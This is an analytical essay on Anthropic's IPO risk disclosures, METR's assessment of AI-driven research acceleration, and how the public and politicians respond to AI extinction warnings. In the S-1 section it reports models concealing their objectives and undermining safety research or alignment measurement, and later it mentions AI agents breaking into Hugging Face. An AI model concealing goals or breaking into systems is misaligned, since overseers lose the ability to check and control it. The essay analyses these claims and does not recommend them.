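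The website The State of AI argues that existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because the warnings set it apart from competitors. In the filing, the company made them as a legal statement to people deciding whether to give it money. This is a real difference, but it works mostly in one direction. Lawyers worry about the risk they forgot to mention, and seldom about the one they exaggerated. Suppose they see a 1 in 10,000 chance that leaving out a warning leads to a $10 billion loss in court. The expected cost is

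0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million,

which is a lot to pay for one missing sentence. They would therefore add the sentence even if every manager thought the danger remote. A warning in an S-1 shows that the company considers a risk worth mentioning but not that it considers the risk likely.

The length of a risk-factors section is also a poor guide. Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risk factors, while SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic used 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and it makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to humanity's survival.

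Anthropic's more specific statements are more informative than its general phrase about existential risks. It wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or the training of later models. It said models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These statements resemble what Jakub Pachocki wrote about monitoring at OpenAI. They are hard to explain as advertising, because they tell buyers that Anthropic may become less able to check its own product.

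Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made the opposite complaint, that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem, and tried to sound as normal as it could. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. The company would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic had to satisfy its lawyers and still sell the shares, so the filing is probably a compromise between disclosing the danger and playing it down.

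Anthropic's leaders can't easily blame shareholders for what they do next. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, chooses most of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against the public benefit named in its charter. Money owed to suppliers may limit the founders more than investors do. Mills puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so Anthropic would still owe those payments if it slowed down for safety.

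### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The most informative change came after the first filing. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI and not from extra computing power or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

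In an early November amendment to its S-1, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on 10 November, it said it had decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that on 9 November the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the 10 November statement, which was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

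This disclosure is better evidence than the passage on existential risk. Any AI company could copy a general warning into its filing, but Anthropic was reporting a specific decision it had made under its own policy. A company risks misleading investors if it keeps saying something "may" happen after deciding that it has. However, the threshold does not measure the chance of disaster, so a company that expected fast AI research to be perfectly safe could have made the same disclosure.

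### What METR found

Five days before that amendment, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation. Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training progress, and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

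Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains where the public part of this estimate comes from. METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the tasks were assumed to be, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A fairly slow period before late 2025 may also make the later speed-up look bigger than it is. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

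METR attributed very roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the total pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about

1 + 0.80 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

the earlier rate. Whether that counts as a doubling due to AI depends on how strictly one reads the policy, and the uncertainty in both numbers is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2.

The difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR is more troubling. In its August risk report, according to Brinsa, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, so "about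 two" would have been a fairer summary than "not yet".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It objects mainly to how Anthropic justified that conclusion, and finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar objection to the February risk report. It accepted that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

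Readers can't check most of the evidence for the November estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, and that the company said this protected information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Protecting such information is a good reason if the details would help rivals go faster, but a company guarding trade secrets would give the same reason. That reason doesn't explain the August wording, because Anthropic could have published its uncertainty about the factor of two without revealing any method.

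### The outside evaluators

In September Amodei promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The METR investigation had begun a month earlier, so he was partly extending an existing arrangement. Other work had been done with narrower access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the risk report alone, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. For the investigation of research speed, METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where Anthropic had made cuts.

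METR still had less access than an employee. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked nor was allowed to try the unreleased models itself. But Anthropic took a risk by letting in a critic that might embarrass it two weeks before a share sale, even if the critic couldn't publish everything. Chan and Huamani (2026) put the embarrassing part in their headline, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They report that METR takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models.

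METR's finding shows that Amodei's own company was speeding up while he was asking the industry to slow down, and that his warning had not by itself changed this. It doesn't show that he was insincere, because he had given the acceleration as a reason for asking.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades what companies say

The Future of Life Institute's safety index grades companies partly on how openly they discuss extreme risks. To assess this, its reviewers get a file of executives' quotations, company posts and signatures on joint statements. The table summarises the late 2025 file for six of the companies.

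| Company | Official communications on extreme risks | Leaders' own remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Regular and explicit |
| OpenAI | Occasional | Occasional, with Altman more optimistic over time |
| Google DeepMind | Rare | Regular from DeepMind's leaders, but not from Google's |
| Meta | Rare | Rare, with the strongest arguments against existential risk |
| xAI | None | Frequent warnings from Musk |
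| Z.ai (China) | None | Increasing, and its chief executive signed the 2025 call for a prohibition |

The file helps reviewers see changes such as Altman's and notice companies that say nothing. But a company can easily do well on a measure of how often its leaders warn people without acting on those warnings. Anthropic would have done equally well the day before and the day after it dropped its promise to pause. Other parts of the index cover conduct, so the communication grade is not a safety grade.

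The table also can't distinguish concealment from disagreement. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and if he meant it, he was being as candid as Amodei. A company that privately feared a catastrophe and said nothing would be far worse, but it would look much the same. The selection of statements is also a problem. The Future of Life Institute records that Google's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, although Pichai spoke about losing control in 2023 and called the risk "pretty high" in 2025. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has its own view of what a responsible executive should say.

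### The argument that careful companies should lead

Anthropic mainly defends building technology it fears by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. When it dropped the promise to pause, it said that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A careful company with leading models can do safety research on them, show competitors what is possible and influence the rules. These arguments have some merit, since a laboratory that had stopped in 2023 would have had no advanced models for METR to investigate.

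But every competitor can use the same argument. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they didn't trust it enough, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to both. Each group thought it would be more careful than the existing laboratories, but at most one of them can be the most careful. Each new laboratory also gave the others another competitor.

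Whether a careful newcomer helps depends on how much it speeds up the race. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence first with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful one, whose risk would be 10%, then enters and has an even chance of winning. The overall risk falls to

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15%.

If the extra competition leaves both companies less time for safety and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the total risk is back at 20% and the newcomer has not reduced it. If it adds more than five, people would have been safer without the careful company. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The founders of a laboratory are badly placed to estimate them, because they have to judge how careful they are and how much damage their own ambition does.

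A company that races only because its rivals are reckless should want a law that slows every company, including itself. Amodei asked for such a law in November 2026, which fits this defence of racing, although critics accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken particular safety bills. OpenAI's record fits less well, because it opposed rules proposed in California that would have applied to all the leading laboratories.

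## How the public and politicians respond

Researchers and company leaders who warn about extinction may also change what voters fear and what legislators spend their time on. Experiments are the best evidence of such effects, because experimenters choose at random who reads a warning and can compare those people with the rest. Polls cover more people but seldom show why an opinion changed.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

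In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk distracts from real problems, encourages investment in AI and weakens the case for regulating it. They also thought it let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied with a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, objected that the editors lacked the expertise to be nearly sure enough to dismiss the worries of leading AI scientists as fearmongering. He didn't claim that AI would cause a disaster. He also asked why people shouldn't care about both present and future harm. That question doesn't fully answer the editorial, because a government with ten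 officials working on AI has to decide what they do each day. Price accepted that time and money are limited, but took this as a reason for people working on the two kinds of harm to cooperate.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, went through the distraction argument premise by premise. The argument starts from the claim that talk of extinction increases investment, gives executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. It also rests on the assumption that these effects take attention away from present harm.

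The paper finds little support for either premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and probably for the surge in worry too. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Its examples show that politicians still deal with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of its authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

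### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their predictions before each experiment so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

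One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in writing style.

People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. A difference of about that size would result if a quarter of the readers raised their ratings by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

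Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In February they even rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing such harms. The result most favourable to *Nature*'s editors came in May, when readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If headlines had no effect on anyone, about

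69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of those tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a correction for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold. When they asked the same question in June, the catastrophe group's rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance.

These experiments address only part of the editors' complaint. A respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so they have to choose which dangers to focus on. The participants also read five headlines once, while the editors were worried about years of coverage. Given these results, a warning about extinction probably doesn't immediately make people care less about bias or misinformation. In the June experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a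 catastrophe.

### An alarming packet and a Harvard lecture

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model thinks, affects how people see it. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to most of the answers.

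To check that reading could change people's minds in a single session, they gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

The evidence is much stronger for the first change than for the second. Hou and colleagues found that the data fitted a real change better than no change by a factor of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. They asked the same question about society before and after the reading but different questions about testing, which may explain part of the second shift. The result was inconclusive for views on whether people might lose control of AI, the topic most closely related to human extinction. The analysis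 also measured only the change among the 97 readers, without subtracting any change among people who read the neutral packets.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Attendees estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed "largely unimpeded", so the results don't measure how likely governments are to step in.

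The medians make the rise look larger than it was. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median, the 45th of the 89 ranked answers, therefore jumped by 20 points when it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the attendees chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that an argument has the most effect the first time someone hears it, though ten experts are too few to show much.

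Attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Even before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey in 2024. The audience's reaction is therefore a poor guide to how the undergraduates would have reacted, let alone the general public.

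There was also no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change the arguments caused. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a speaker who plainly hoped they would, and others because they thought harder the second time. Suppose a similar audience had heard a lecture about something else and raised its mean by two points between the two surveys. The best estimate of the effect of Soares's event would then be

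6.4 − 2 = 4.4 points.

About 180 people attended the talk, of whom 89 completed both surveys and 40 completed only the first. If unimpressed people were less likely to complete the second, the results from those 89 would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

### What people tell pollsters

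The share of Americans who seem to fear that AI will end humanity depends heavily on the question asked. The 2023 figures in the table come from YouGov. The others come from a Yahoo News poll, as reported in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026); a poll by the magazine *The Argument*, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026); and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

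| Date | Sample | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely | SmarterArticles |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
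| Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |

The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that fear almost tripled between June and September. *The Argument* asked whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that could happen. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully answer no to the first question and "very concerned" to the second, because the outcome would be so terrible.

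People also readily agree that a catastrophe is likely when a pollster suggests it. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said so of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. Their answers are not always consistent. A separate YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. More people, 46%, had been concerned about AI alone, even though AI is a technology.

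Very few voters treat extinction from AI as a political priority. In the poll by *The Argument*, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't put AI there. So only about

27% − 25% = 2%

of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is 2 in 27, or about 7%, of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% of voters in general. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and compares it with abortion in the United States. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how strongly voters would react when it happened.

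Most people worry about more immediate harms. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, which YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Fewer were worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals, governments or terrorists using it. Asked to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases. This figure isn't comparable with the 64% worried about job losses, because respondents could pick as many worries as they liked.

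An AI company has an interest in how such a survey turns out, but some of the results reflect badly on the industry. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure for the federal government was 20%.

Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. According to Quinnipiac University, 53% of Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% think the opposite. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% see more harm and only 9% see more good, but people could also answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives, but the middle option alone could account for much of the gap.

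### Opinion before and after the September warnings

Polls that repeat a question give better evidence of change than polls that ask different ones. Gallup found that the share of people who see more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

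In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

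The two YouGov polls on extinction were three years apart, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Quinnipiac's poll covers a shorter period. Its result on whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life had changed little since March, despite weeks of headlines about extinction, which suggests a small effect on at least that opinion. People may have become more afraid for humanity without changing what they expected for themselves, but Quinnipiac's repeated question can't show whether they did.

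### Experts and the public

AI experts are less worried about AI than the public across a wide range of subjects. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them for how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they were. On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and thought the scenarios more likely to come true.

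The groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Suppose an expert and a layperson agree that a use of AI has a benefit of 6 and a risk of 5. If the expert counts risk half as heavily as benefit and the layperson counts them equally, the expert values it at

6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5

and the layperson at 6 − 5 = 1. The weights are invented, but Brauner and colleagues found a difference in this direction. Experts who hope to reassure the public by explaining the facts may therefore be disappointed, because the two groups can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. The largest tensions were over subjects such as letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions, where an expert in machine learning has no special authority on what people ought to want.

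### Cruz, Sanders and the British politicians

Politicians reacted within about two days of Coxon's resignation. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Earlier resignations had not drawn a comparable response from both American parties.

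Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, cited the warnings as evidence that the federal government had to act. He wrote that even the companies' own researchers "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". His bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The warnings gave the bill publicity but can't have prompted it, because the two had announced it the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

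The public's support for the bill doesn't seem to be a reaction to Coxon either. The polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68% in favour and 25% against, with majority support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. It published the results the day after his post, so it must have done most or all of the interviews before he wrote it.

Probably fewer than 68% of people would choose to stop AI development if they could choose to slow it instead. Quinnipiac University offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, which is close to what the bill proposes. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down. People who prefer a slowdown may well support a halt if their only alternative is to oppose the bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise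 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's request for pacing than to Sanders's bill.

### Data centres, jobs and the availability cascade

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why Coxon's warning had so much more effect than earlier ones. The first is that many Americans were already angry about AI, mainly because of data centres. Three trackers found that most Americans came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them quickly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Governors of both parties who had once welcomed data centres moved to restrict them.

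The timing fits this explanation, since hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 or when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024. But models also became far more capable after that, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so people had better reasons to believe a warning as well as more reasons to dislike the industry.

Anger about data centres explains the politicians' reaction better than it explains the post's huge audience. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without thinking that AI will kill anyone. But two months before an election, the warnings gave politicians one more reason to take a position that was already popular. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, had won his party's nomination partly by appealing to fears about data centres. After Coxon's post, he called for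 a pause on building data centres and developing AI models.

The second explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People tend to find a claim more plausible when they have heard it often, and they are then more likely to repeat it, so others hear it more often too. The claim can spread widely this way without new evidence, whether it is true or false.

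People can also end up copying one another for perfectly sensible reasons, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. Two people publicly endorse the claim because their own evidence supports it. A third person's evidence points the other way, but the odds that the claim is true are now

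2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 in favour,

so the third person reasonably endorses it as well. Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand endorsements may then contain no more evidence than the first two.

The researchers who backed Coxon do not fit the idea of a cascade well. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks worked on safety at Anthropic and could judge his claims from their own experience, so they were not just repeating what others said. Most of the millions of people who read the post had no such experience and had to rely on others. A cascade may therefore explain how far the post spread, but it is no reason to doubt the staff who confirmed it.

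The polls don't settle the matter. If repetition alone made people more worried, we might expect conservatives to have become more worried too, because they presumably saw many of the same stories. But people give more weight to speakers they trust, so a cascade could spread among liberals and stop there. None of the experiments tested repetition. Those by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues showed that a single exposure can change some opinions a little, which a cascade would need to get started.

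### Why 10% sounds different outside a laboratory

Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade was among the most alarming parts of the September news. He had also written that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reports, so he was talking about systems that nobody has built. No one can count how often superintelligence has killed everyone, so a researcher's 10% is a degree of belief and often combines very different views of the future. For example, a researcher might be 80% confident in a theory on which the risk is 1%, and give the other 20% to a theory on which it is 46%. The overall estimate is

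0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.46 = 0.10.

This person thinks things will most likely be fine but could go badly wrong. This estimate sounds moderate among colleagues who put the chance of a bad outcome at 20% or 50%.

Outside the laboratories, people compare 10% with the risks they accept in ordinary life. Price estimates that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. A 10% risk is a million times higher. Seven people died when the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on the Shuttle, while engineers there thought the chance was nearer 1 in 100, which is a tenth of Hubinger's estimate for AI.

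The outsiders have understood the number correctly, since a risk that comes from uncertainty is just as large. But uncertainty affects what is worth doing next, because research can reduce it. If the researcher in the example could find out which theory was right, the estimate would become either 1% or 46%. That is a good reason to delay a dangerous step until the research is done, provided the downsides of waiting aren't too great.

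Lawrence went further, saying that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or an AI hacker wrecking the economy was too great. Price considers the objection that such reasoning could forbid almost anything, since a critic can always imagine a disaster terrible enough to make a tiny probability matter. He replies that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. This answers the objection well but leaves out what people lose by waiting. Nearly half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top hopes for AI, and a long pause would delay those cures too.
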